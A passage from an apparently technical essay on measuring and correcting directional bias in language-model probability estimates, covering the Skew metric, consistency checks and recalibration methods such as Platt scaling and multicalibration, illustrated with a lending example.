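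The example in the paper's abstract has a similar problem. A model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, and Cho and Koshiyama write that the missing 15 points expose a distortion. The Skew is −15, so the model counts as pessimistic under their formula, even though its averaged estimate of success is 77.5%. If the startup's true chance of success were 50%, the model would be too optimistic in both framings, by 20 points on success and 35 points on failure.

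Cho and Koshiyama define Skew as a measure of internal consistency, not distance from the truth, and advise interpreting its size relative to other models. They left out real outcomes to separate directional asymmetry from calibration error. They also split Skew into two components, the distances of the average success answer and the average failure answer from 50. On that basis, they attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to overclaiming, and they note that models with the same Skew can need different corrections.

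They publish the components for six models, from a smaller run than their main results. The last column below adds the averaged estimate.

| Model | Mean success answer | Mean failure answer | Skew | Success after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
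| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The paper defines classical optimism as a success answer above 50 and a failure answer below 50. None of the six models meets this definition. Gemini Pro 3.1 and, barely, Haiku 4.5 have the reverse pattern, which the paper defines as pessimism, even though both have positive Skews.

The reference point of 50 is also an assumption. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and is nearly accurate about failure, but this is true only if about half the ventures in the scenarios would fail. If 56.6% would fail, Sonnet's success answers are exactly right and it underestimates failure by 7.7 points.

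Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all six rated the same scenarios and the unknown true rate cancels when one model's estimate is subtracted from another's. The models' averaged estimates lie within about five points of each other. Sonnet, the only model with a negative Skew, rates success as slightly more likely than Haiku or Gemini Pro does, though a difference this small could be noise. The models differ about twice as much in how far they overclaim, which is measured by half the Skew and varies by 10.4 points across models. But this comparison can't detect optimism that all six models share equally.

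If the two questions are true opposites, a positive Skew does show that the model overstates the probability of the outcome it is asked about, on average across the two questions. The average signed error is exactly half the Skew, so GPT-5.4's score of +10.0 in the main results means an average overstatement of five points.

Invented scenarios have no outcomes, so they cannot show whether the model is also optimistic. The hospital studies include outcomes but cover only the question about the bad event. To measure a and b separately, a lender would have to ask the model both questions about past projects with known results.

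### How much of the error a gap reveals

In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) measured how much error such checks miss. They built 1,000 small artificial populations in which they could calculate the correct probability exactly, then asked four model set-ups about the same event in two formats, a direct question and a choice between two options. For one event with a true probability of 0.694, a commercial service called Jev gave 0.84 in the first format and 0.97 in the second. Both answers are too high, and their average, 0.905, is 21 points too high. The gap between the answers proves only that they are wrong by at least 6.5 points on average, half the size of the gap.

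Across the four set-ups, half the gap accounted for between 11% and 52% of the average error. The more consistent system could be the less accurate one. Kev, a small open-weight model, gave two answers that differed by 6 points on average, compared with 19 for Jev, but Kev's average error was 29 points, compared with 19 for Jev. Three of the four set-ups use models with only four billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to the size of leading models' errors.

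Newer and larger models do better on simple checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that their probabilities for a complete set of possibilities typically summed to within two points of 100%. That is much closer than most OptimismBench scores, but the two sets of questions differ. Potash's questions supply evidence such as track records and inspection logs, and many have an answer that the model can calculate, whereas OptimismBench's scenarios require more judgment.

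Potash also used a harder check. In one item, the model estimates the probability that a textile plant will close, given conflicting news reports. In separate requests, it estimates the probability that one newspaper is careful, the probability of closure if it is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careless. The last three estimates are enough to calculate the first. In every model, the direct estimate was less accurate when it disagreed with the calculated one. When the two differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, or about 12 percentage points near a probability of 50%, the direct estimate's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they nearly agreed.

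A lender could use such disagreements to choose which applications a person should review, but not to decide which number to trust. When the disagreement was large, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of the persistent inconsistency also varied from item to item, so a fixed correction cannot remove it, as Potash points out.

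A gap can also come from the wording or layout of the question. Braun found a tendency to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Chen and Li asked a small post-trained Qwen model about events and their opposites, and the two probabilities summed to 180% on average. When they swapped the order and the labels of the "yes" and "no" options, the sum's average deviation from 100% fell from 80 points to 44.

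Even a small gap does not rule out such effects. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models whether they approved or opposed actions in moral dilemmas, using many equivalent wordings. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna showed a difference of −0.08 between opposite yes-or-no questions on a scale from −1 to +1, which is indistinguishable from zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied the labels, their order and the question independently, the model showed a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict. Moral judgments are not forecasts, so the size of this effect may not carry over to probabilities of success.

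### Does removing the gap improve forecasts?

Averaging the two framings has one mathematical guarantee. For any inverted pair,

(a² + b²)/2 = (Skew/2)² + ((a − b)/2)²

The left side is the expected squared error from picking one of the two questions at random, and the last term is the squared error of the average. Averaging therefore beats a random choice whenever Skew is not zero, but the gain is usually small. GPT-5.4's Skew has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 7, so averaging would improve its Brier score by about 0.004 compared with a random choice.

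A lender who always asks about success gets no such guarantee. If the success answer is correct and the failure answer is ten points too high, averaging makes the estimated chance of success five points too low. Chen and Li also found that averaging can lead to worse decisions. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, acting on the average of Jev's two answers led to a mean penalty of 0.0989 per case, compared with 0.0965 for acting on the direct question alone.

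*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate. The researchers ran ten checks on forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, and compared the results with Brier scores on questions that resolved in 2024. Their negation check uses inverted pairs but ignores the sign of the gap, and the paper notes that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes it. Violations of this check correlated with Brier scores at 0.60 on questions from forecasting sites and −0.36 on questions generated from news articles. On the second set, forecasters that violated the check more tended to be more accurate. A check on conditional probabilities tracked accuracy much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71.

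They also tried to improve the forecasts with ArbitrageForecaster, which asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers toward consistency. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but were not reliably more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent test of repair in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026 from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its opposite, stricter and looser versions and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 forecast every question separately, using web search limited to earlier news. Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of adjusting the forecasts.

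| Method | Learned from outcomes? | Change in Brier score | Change in squared negation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | Yes | −9.32% | −89% |
| Average of ten runs | No | −6.57% | −76% |
| Projection onto consistent forecasts | No | −2.79% | −100% |
| Platt scaling with a fixed slope | No | +1.68% | +61% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile its forecasts | No | +3.98% | −100% |

Projection replaces the forecasts with the closest set that satisfies all the logical rules, which means averaging when a single pair is inverted. It removed every inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.79%. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a candidate who is given a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they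 are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct and projection makes it wrong.

Using only the original questions and their opposites would probably not have helped. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.1517 on the originals and 0.1765 on the opposites, with a mean squared gap of 0.0468. By the formula above, the average of the two framings would score about 0.1641 − 0.0468/4 = 0.152, no better than the originals alone.

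The trained reconciler is a smaller language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that takes the related forecasts and GPT-5.1's reasoning for each and outputs revised probabilities. Yuan and colleagues trained it on earlier questions with known outcomes, rewarding accuracy, consistency and closeness to the original forecasts. Without the consistency reward, the Brier score improved by 9.69%, statistically indistinguishable from the full method's 9.32%. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.67%. The accuracy gain therefore seems to come from learning how GPT-5.1's reasoning relates to outcomes, with little or no contribution from the consistency reward.

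Averaging ten runs of the same question did nearly as well as the reconciler without using any outcomes, and the difference in Brier score was not significant. Averaging also cut the squared negation error by 76%. If the runs are independent, this implies that about 85% of the original negation error was random variation between runs. A lender who asks each question once will therefore see many gaps not caused by a stable bias. Yuan and colleagues measure accuracy only by squared error, so their results do not show whether GPT-5.1 leaned toward "yes" or "no", or whether any method removed such a lean.

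The Platt scaling in this comparison multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by √3, or about 1.73, with no intercept. This makes forecasts more extreme, on the theory that language models hedge too much, but it also tends to widen existing gaps. It changes GPT-5.4-mini's average answers from 57.3% and 55.8% to 62.5% and 60.0%, and the Skew rises from +13.1 to +22.4. Both answers rise because both were already above 50%. Near 0% and 100%, gaps shrink instead because answers have little room to move. Answers of 95% and 10% become 99.4% and 2.2%, and the excess over 100% falls from 5 points to 1.6.

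If a pair sums to 100%, this formula keeps it consistent even when it makes the error worse. The coherent optimist's answers of 72% and 28% become 84% and 16%. The Skew is still zero, but the overestimate for a project with a 62% chance of success grows from 10 points to 22. Yuan and colleagues took the slope from earlier work instead of fitting it to outcomes, so their result does not show how a fitted Platt curve would have performed.

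## What can standard recalibration correct when outcomes are known?

With enough known outcomes, a recalibration layer can remove any bias that is the same for all cases with a given stated probability. It can't remove a bias that depends on information it isn't given, such as the applicant's industry or the wording of the question. The lender's choice of inputs to the layer therefore often matters more than the type of curve it fits.

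### What a slope and an intercept can fix

Temperature scaling leaves a rating of 0.50 unchanged for every T and cannot move any other rating across 0.50. It therefore cannot correct a rating of 0.50 for projects that succeed 40% of the time.

Temperature scaling also does badly on the always-high model from the first section, which rates projects at 0.72 when 62% succeed and at 0.42 when 32% succeed. Lowering 0.72 to 0.62 requires a T of 1.93, but lowering 0.42 to 0.32 requires a T of 0.43. With equal numbers of projects at each rating, the T that minimizes log loss is about 1.4, which gives 0.66 and 0.44. The average signed error falls only from +0.10 to +0.08, and the ratings for the weaker projects end up 12 points too high instead of 10.

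Platt scaling fixes both ratings with a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of −0.44. Fitting the intercept also guarantees that the average signed error is zero on the cases used to fit the curve. This is because the derivative of log loss with respect to the intercept b is the sum of (corrected probability − outcome) over those cases, and the sum is zero at the minimum. Temperature scaling lacks this property, but beta calibration has it because of its constant c, and isotonic regression has it because each step equals the average outcome of its cases.

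Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had eight models rate texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness. The models also gave a probability that each rating would fall within a set distance of the human rating. The researchers then fitted recalibration curves using about 1,000 labels for each of nine datasets. The table shows the averages for four of the models.

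| Model | ECE: original | ECE: temperature | ECE: Platt | Brier: original | Brier: temperature | Brier: Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.533 | 0.256 | 0.031 | 0.485 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.403 | 0.251 | 0.023 | 0.376 | 0.258 | 0.161 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.431 | 0.212 | 0.024 | 0.419 | 0.251 | 0.193 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.517 | 0.225 | 0.018 | 0.493 | 0.250 | 0.179 |

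Temperature scaling left all four models with a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as always answering 0.50. This is probably because the models were confident in ratings that were mostly wrong. Temperature scaling could lower their confidence to 0.50 but no further, whereas Platt scaling could lower it to the true success rate.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer temperature scaling. They argue that it preserves the ranking of cases, while the other methods squeeze the scores into a narrow range around the average success rate. They call this "resolution collapse". But Platt scaling also preserves the ranking when its slope is positive, and its Brier scores are lower than temperature scaling's for every model in the table.

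The range is probably narrow because the original confidence scores contained little information. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard decomposition of the Brier score into squared calibration error plus the variance of outcomes among cases with the same score. A scalar map can remove the first part but can't separate cases that share a score. GPT-5-mini's final Brier score of 0.157 is what a constant forecast of 19.5% would get if 19.5% of the ratings were right. Similarly, a lender could remove all of a model's directional bias and still be unable to tell strong projects from weak ones.

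In forecasting, Platt scaling has mostly been used to correct hedging. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten AI agents search the news and forecast independently. One agent, using OpenAI's o3 model, estimated the chance that a 14-year-old swimming record would stand for another month. It calculated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but then lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.

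Alur and colleagues correct forecasts that are too close to 0.5 by multiplying their log-odds by √3, with no intercept. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, this improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Learning the correction from outcomes on the same benchmark gave 0.1071, only slightly better, and isotonic regression gave 0.1097. The largest gains were on forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8.

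This correction is temperature scaling with a T of 0.58, so it doesn't remove a lean toward "yes" or "no". It raises a forecast of 0.60 to 0.67, which helps if 0.60 was too cautious and hurts if it was already too high. The best slope also depends on the forecaster. A slope of 1.72, almost the same as this correction's √3, worked best for the median forecasts of human superforecasters, but √3 made GPT-5.1's Brier score worse in the later test by Yuan and colleagues. A lender should therefore fit the slope to its own model's record instead of reusing one from another forecaster.

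### One curve for two framings

A correction that works for one question can make the answer to the opposite question worse. Suppose a lender's model rates a project's chance of success at 0.60 when the true chance is 0.50. The log-odds of 0.60 are 0.405, so a Platt curve with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.405 brings the estimate to 0.50. If the lender then changes its form to ask for the probability of failure but keeps the same correction, the error can double.

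| Type of error | Success: stated | Success: corrected | Failure: stated | Failure: corrected | Failure: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent optimism | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Overclaiming | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The coherent optimist already underestimates failure by 10 points, and the layer increases this to 19. For the overclaimer, the same layer is exactly right. Past answers to the success question look identical in both cases, so the lender can't tell from them which result to expect.

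The lender could instead convert each failure answer into a success answer before correcting it. This works for the coherent optimist, whose 0.40 chance of failure converts to a 0.60 chance of success and is corrected to 0.50. But the overclaimer's 0.60 chance of failure converts to a 0.40 chance of success and is corrected to 0.31. That implies a 0.69 chance of failure, which is 19 points too high.

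Fitting one curve to both questions doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the lender asks both questions about every past project and pools the answers. A coherent optimistic model that answers s for success answers 1 − s for failure, and exactly one of the two outcomes occurs. Changing the sign of the intercept b therefore swaps the log losses of the two questions, so the total loss is the same at b and −b. Because log loss is also convex in b, its minimum is at b = 0, so the fitted Platt curve has no intercept however optimistic the model is.

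The solution is to fit a separate intercept for each framing. In the example, the coherent optimist needs −0.405 for success and +0.405 for failure, while the overclaimer needs −0.405 for both. The signs of the intercepts therefore distinguish optimism from overclaiming, which Skew does not. This requires no additional outcomes, because a project that has failed provides a label for both the success question and the failure question.

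### One curve for two domains

Opposite errors in two domains can also cancel, as with the restaurants and dental practices in the first section. Suppose the two are equally common and the model gives each business a 0.60 probability of success, but 50% of the restaurants and 70% of the dental practices succeed.

A scalar map has to give both kinds of business the same corrected probability, m. Its error is m − 0.50 for restaurants and m − 0.70 for dental practices. These errors differ by 0.20, so at least one must be 0.10 or larger in size. More data or a more flexible curve cannot change this. The problem is less severe when the model tends to give the two groups different scores, because the score then partly indicates the type of business.

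*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri et al., 2024) gives a similar example in which a model assigns 0.8 confidence to every answer but is right 65% of the time in one group of questions and 95% in the other.

A lender can check for this problem if it already suspects that industry matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar developed a way to look for it without choosing groups in advance. Their method uses a small neural network to place each input at a point in space, then estimates the model's error at a new point by averaging the errors of labelled cases nearby. With e for signed error and d for distance from the new point, the estimate is

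estimated error = Σ w·e / Σ w, where w = exp(−d²/h²)

The number h controls how quickly a case's influence fades with distance. Training adjusts where the network places the inputs to make the squares of these local averages as large as possible. Overestimates and underestimates in the same neighborhood cancel and bring the average near zero, so training favors separating them. Isolating every case could also make the squares large, because a case with no neighbors appears to have an error as large as its own random outcome. The method therefore penalizes points with too few neighbors.

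To test whether this works, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated 10,000 cases in three clusters. The model's log-odds were too high by 1 in one cluster, too low by 1 in another and correct in the third. The pooled data looked close to calibrated, but the method's error estimates on test cases had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. The method had no information about each case's cluster.

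They then studied twelve language models on four benchmarks. Three consist of exam questions, and in the fourth a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. For each of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, they used the estimated errors to find an overconfident region and an underconfident one. In 18 combinations, the calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region contained 41% of the test cases on average. Some other combinations showed mostly uniform overconfidence, which a scalar map can correct.

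Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often worsened it for cases that were already well calibrated. A correction based on the local estimates improved both the overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening the well-calibrated cases. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest where the errors varied most between inputs. In several model families, this variation increased with model size.

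The tests show that a calibration curve that looks good overall can hide large errors in opposite directions in real data. But they measured confidence in an answer, so they don't show that optimism about events varies in the same way. All twelve models were also base models, which the researchers chose partly because their confidence scores are more spread out.

### Corrections that use the group

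The simplest remedy for the domain trap is to add a separate intercept for each group to the Platt curve. The average signed error on the fitting data is then zero within every group, by the same derivative argument as before. Errors can still cancel inside a group, for example if the model overrates strong restaurants and underrates weak ones.

Multicalibration is a stricter standard. It requires the average error to be zero at every score level within every group, even when groups overlap. Suppose the lender receives equal numbers of four kinds of application, all rated 0.60, with these success rates:

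| | In English | In Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 45% | 55% |
| Dental practices | 65% | 75% |

The lender specifies four overlapping groups, namely restaurants, dental practices, English applications and Spanish applications. The basic algorithm that Detommaso and colleagues describe repeatedly looks for the combination of group and score with the largest squared average error, weighted by its share of cases, and shifts those cases by the average error. In this example it proceeds as follows:

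1. Restaurants rated 0.60 succeed 50% of the time, so their rating falls to 0.50. (Dental practices have an equally large error, so the algorithm could also start with them.)
2. Spanish applications still rated 0.60 are now all dental practices and succeed 75% of the time, so their rating rises to 0.75.
3. The dental practices still at 0.60 are all English applications and succeed 65% of the time, so their rating rises to 0.65.
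4. Spanish applications rated 0.50 are all restaurants and succeed 55% of the time, so their rating rises to 0.55.
5. The restaurants still at 0.50 are all English applications and succeed 45% of the time, so their rating falls to 0.45.

The algorithm has to repeat its corrections because the groups overlap. After the first step, ratings for restaurants were calibrated overall, but were still too low for their Spanish applications and too high for their English ones. Each shift lowers the Brier score on the labelled data, apart from small rounding effects.

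Some combinations can contain only a handful of outcomes, though, and a shift based on so few mostly fits noise. Detommaso and colleagues therefore use broader score ranges, such as all ratings up to 0.50, and fit a Platt-style curve in each range instead of adding a constant. They also stop making corrections when the next combination is too small or the Brier score on separate data no longer improves.

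They tested these methods on four older, mostly small models answering questions in sixteen subjects. The figures below are simple averages of their results across subjects.

| Method | Squared calibration error within subjects |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.091 |
| One Platt-style curve for all cases | 0.027 |
| Basic multicalibration | 0.041 |
| Multicalibration with the safeguards | 0.023 |

Most of the improvement came from a single recalibration curve that ignored the groups, and basic multicalibration did worse than that curve. Grouping may have helped less because the groups came from a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about each prompt rather than from the official subject labels. Another possible reason is that the models were overconfident in most subjects, so correcting each subject separately added little.

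Results from forecasting are similarly modest. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, corrected forecasts on ForecastBench, whose questions come from nine sources. He used a Platt curve with a shared slope and intercept plus an offset for each source:

corrected probability = σ(a·logit(s) + b + offset for the source)

The fitting procedure adds the sum of the squared offsets to the log loss, which keeps each offset close to zero unless the outcomes strongly support a larger one. Murphy reports accuracy as a Brier Index, equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. When Kimi K2.5 did not see market prices, ordinary Platt scaling raised its index by 1.48 points, and the version with offsets raised it by 1.80. When it did, the gains were 0.72 and 0.98. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear improvement overall.

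He describes the forecasts as overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, an economic database. An offset moves all forecasts for a source's questions in the same direction, so it can correct a directional bias but not symmetrical overconfidence, which would need a separate slope for that source.

The case for separate corrections is clearer across languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in many languages. Llama 3 was well calibrated in English, with an ECE of 4.6%, but tended to be underconfident in the other languages, where its ECE averaged 23.1%. Aya, a model designed for multilingual use, was overconfident in every language.

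Fitting one temperature to all languages slightly worsened Llama 3's ECE on a separate test set, from 22.4% to 23.4%. One isotonic curve reduced it only to 20.2%. For Aya, whose errors were mostly in the same direction, a single isotonic curve reduced ECE from 24.4% to 9.2%.

For each language, Zhou and colleagues then took confidence from the internal layers that were better calibrated in that language than the final layer, and fitted a separate isotonic curve. Llama 3's ECE fell to 3.1% and Aya's to 3.5%. Much of the improvement came from choosing the layers, which alone reduced Llama 3's ECE to 6.0%. A lender that uses a model through a commercial service usually can't see the internal layers, so it could only fit the curves. Llama 3's Brier score improved much less than its ECE, from 0.230 to 0.205.

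### How many outcomes a correction needs

If a group's true success rate is p, the standard error of the rate observed in n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, 400 outcomes give a standard error of 0.5/20 = 0.025, or 2.5 points, which is enough to detect a five-point bias at about two standard errors. Rarer events need fewer outcomes for the same standard error, such as 144 at a rate of 10%.

A lender with 6 domains, 10 languages and 2 framings has 120 cells, so at 400 labels per cell it needs 48,000 labels. By comparison, Murphy's main test covered 791 resolved events. Manggala and colleagues suggest around 50 labels for each score bin within a group, which gives a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

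One outcome can provide more than one label. If the lender asks both the success and the failure question about each project, 24,000 outcomes provide all 48,000 labels. The lender could also translate past applications into the other nine languages, so that each outcome provides a label in every language. But translated applications may not resemble those that speakers of each language write.

The lender can also reduce the number of labels it needs by assuming that the effects of domain and language are additive. The model's bias on Spanish restaurant applications would then be the sum of an overall bias, a restaurant effect and a Spanish effect. For each framing, the lender would estimate 15 coefficients (one overall, five for domains and nine for languages) instead of 60 separate biases. If every combination of domain and language has the same number of outcomes, about 400 × 15 = 6,000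 outcomes give the same 2.5-point standard error. The lender should still fit the two framings separately, because if the model is more coherently optimistic about restaurants, the restaurant effect is positive for success and negative for failure.

The additive model misses any bias that appears only in a particular combination, such as health businesses applying in Chinese. Partial pooling allows for such exceptions while still sharing information between cells. In its simplest form, it estimates each cell's bias as a weighted average:

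estimate = w × (cell's own average error) + (1 − w) × (average error over all cells)

w = τ² / (τ² + 0.25/n)

Here n is the number of labels in the cell, and τ is the standard deviation of the true bias across cells. The 0.25 is the variance of a single outcome when the chance of success is 50%. The more labels a cell has, the more its estimated bias depends on its own record and the less on the other cells. Murphy's penalty on the offsets has a similar effect, although he sets its strength in advance instead of estimating τ.

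If the lender knows τ and the overall average well, a typical error of 2.5 points requires 400 − 0.25/τ² labels per cell.

| True spread between cells (τ) | Labels per cell | Labels for 120 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 375 | 45,000 |
| 5 points | 300 | 36,000 |
| 3 points | 122 | about 14,700 |
| 2.5 points | 0 | only enough to estimate the overall average and τ |

Partial pooling therefore saves many labels only when the cells are similar. With a spread of 3 points and 122 labels per cell, w is about 0.31, so if one cell's bias is 10 points above the average, the estimate will on average capture only about 3 of those points and be about 7 points too low. A borrower in an unusual cell can get a badly wrong probability even though the correction works well on average across cells.

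Overclaiming probably varies little between languages, since the 1.5-point spread in OptimismBench's Skew is only 0.75 points per answer. The lender needs outcomes from many different cells to learn how much coherent optimism varies.

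## Does a correction fitted in one setting carry over to another?

Few lenders could collect hundreds of outcomes for every combination of industry, language and framing. A lender with plenty of outcomes for restaurants that apply in English might instead reuse the restaurant correction for farms, for applications in Tamil, or for the next version of its model. This works only if projects with the same rating succeed equally often in both settings. Studies from 2026 show that this condition often fails and that even a few outcomes from the new setting can help.

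Reusing a correction is most harmful when the bias changes direction between settings. Suppose restaurants rated 0.72 succeed 62% of the time, so the correction lowers 0.72 to 0.62. If farms rated 0.72 succeed 77% of the time, the model's probability for them was already five points too low, and applying the restaurant correction makes it 15 points too low.

### From one subject to another

Afrin and Shihab tested this kind of reuse with thirteen language models acting as judges. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then estimated the probability that the other model's answer was correct. The questions came from eight domains, including mathematics, summarization and computer code, with 40 items in each.

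The researchers split each domain's items into sets of 24 and 16. To move a correction from mathematics to code, for example, they fitted it on 24 mathematics items and tested it on 24 code items. The other 16 code items supplied local labels for comparison. Eight domains give 56 such moves per judge, or 728 for thirteen judges. Repeating the test for eight judges with answers from a second model added 448, for a total of 1,176.

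The table covers the 448 main transfers, which use the eight smallest judges. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the Brier score was worse with the correction than without it.

| Correction | Where the labels came from | Mean change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
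| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 local items | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 local items | −0.171 | 9% |

The 95% intervals for the harm rates are 18% to 48% for borrowed Platt scaling, 2% to 26% for borrowed temperature scaling and 0% to 24% for local temperature scaling. These intervals are too wide for the harm rates alone to establish that local temperature scaling is safer than borrowed temperature scaling.

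Temperature scaling probably did well because the original scores were so bad. Their mean Brier score was 0.414, whereas answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. The best method in the table reduced the mean to 0.243. Most of that gain could come from pulling extreme scores toward 0.5, which helps an overconfident judge in almost any subject. But temperature scaling can't remove a general bias toward "correct".

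Platt scaling can remove directional bias, but its intercept depends on how often answers were right in the original domain. In a fifth of the fits, the slope was almost zero, so Platt scaling gave nearly every answer a probability equal to the original domain's success rate. If 90% of answers were right in the original domain and 40% are right in the new one, predicting 0.90 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.49, of which 0.25 comes from the gap between the two success rates.

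Sixteen local labels are also too few to measure directional bias. Near a success rate of 50%, the standard error with 16 outcomes is 12.5 percentage points, which is larger than the ten-point optimistic bias in the lender's example. The study supports using 16 labels to reduce extreme overconfidence, but correcting directional bias requires many more.

Borrowed corrections did worse with stronger judges, as the changes in Brier score show.

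| Judges | Brier score without correction | Platt scaling from another domain | Platt scaling on 16 local items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters | 0.414 | −0.052 | −0.136 |
| Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | +0.018 | −0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | +0.052 | −0.052 |

A judge with better original scores has less to gain from any correction, so a mismatch between domains can easily outweigh the benefit. With the four mid-sized judges, Platt scaling fitted in another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only judge close to the models that lenders now use, and one judge is too few to establish the trend.

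Afrin and Shihab also simulated a decision in which a system accepts an answer if its probability is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining. Without correction, the average penalty was 0.507. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven domains raised it to 0.728, because it pushed many scores below the cutoff and reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. Abstaining every time would have given an average penalty of 0.5, so even the uncorrected judges did no better than that.

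Comparing success rates in two settings is not a reliable way for a lender to spot a bad transfer. In the main tests, the gap between the rates had a correlation of only 0.25 with the harm from Platt scaling, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second model's answers, the correlation fell to 0.09. Two settings can even have identical success rates and need opposite corrections. Suppose half the projects in each of two regions are rated 0.25 and half 0.75. In the first region the ratings are exactly right, but in the second the projects rated 0.25 succeed 75% of the time and those rated 0.75 succeed 25% of the time. Both regions have a 50% success rate, yet a correction that is perfect in the first is wrong by 50 percentage points for every project in the second.

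The researchers also derived a statistical test that can prove, from success rates and average scores, that a correction fitted in another setting is bad. With 1,024 labels from each domain, the test detected only 13% of the bad corrections. A lender with that many local outcomes could fit its own curve instead.

These numbers may not carry over to lending. The items were all in English, and each transfer had only 24 test items. The judges were also given a reference answer and estimated whether an existing answer was right, rather than forecasting an event.

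### Two assumptions that allow a correction without new labels

A lender with no outcome data from the new setting can adjust a correction fitted elsewhere if it knows how the two settings differ. Statisticians usually assume one of two kinds of difference.

Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but each kind of case keeps the same chance of success. The remedy is importance weighting, which refits the correction after giving each old case the weight

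weight = share of such cases in the new setting ÷ share of such cases in the old setting

In the earlier example, a model rated every business 0.60, but 50% of restaurants and 70% of dental practices succeeded. Suppose restaurants made up 80% of past applications but will make up 20% of new ones. Overall, 54% of the past businesses succeeded, so an unweighted layer changes 0.60 to 0.54. Importance weighting gives each restaurant a weight of 0.25 and each dental practice a weight of 4, which raises the corrected probability to 0.66, the right average for the new mix. The lender can calculate these weights by counting restaurants and dental practices, without waiting for any new loans to resolve.

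Under label shift, the overall success rate changes, but successful projects still look like earlier successful projects, and failures like earlier failures. A recession might come close to this if it doubled the number of failures without changing what a typical failing business writes in its application. If the success rate moves from π to π′, the remedy multiplies the odds of every corrected probability:

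new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

If the rate falls from 60% to 40%, the odds are multiplied by 0.44, so a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.51. This is the same as subtracting 0.81 from the intercept of a Platt curve.

The lender doesn't know π′ without labels, but can estimate it. It starts with the old rate and averages the probabilities for the new cases. It takes that average as the new rate, adjusts every probability with the formula and averages again, repeating until the rate stops changing. This is a form of the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm.

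Afrin and Shihab confirmed that both remedies work when their assumptions hold. In their artificial test of importance weighting, high scores were common in the old data and low scores in the new. The chance of being right followed a pattern that a Platt curve cannot represent. Ordinary Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.324, and estimated weights reduced it to 0.256, about as good as the true weights. In the test for label shift, the EM adjustment reduced the score from 0.233 to 0.214. Using the true new rate gave 0.173, so the estimate achieved about a third of the possible gain.

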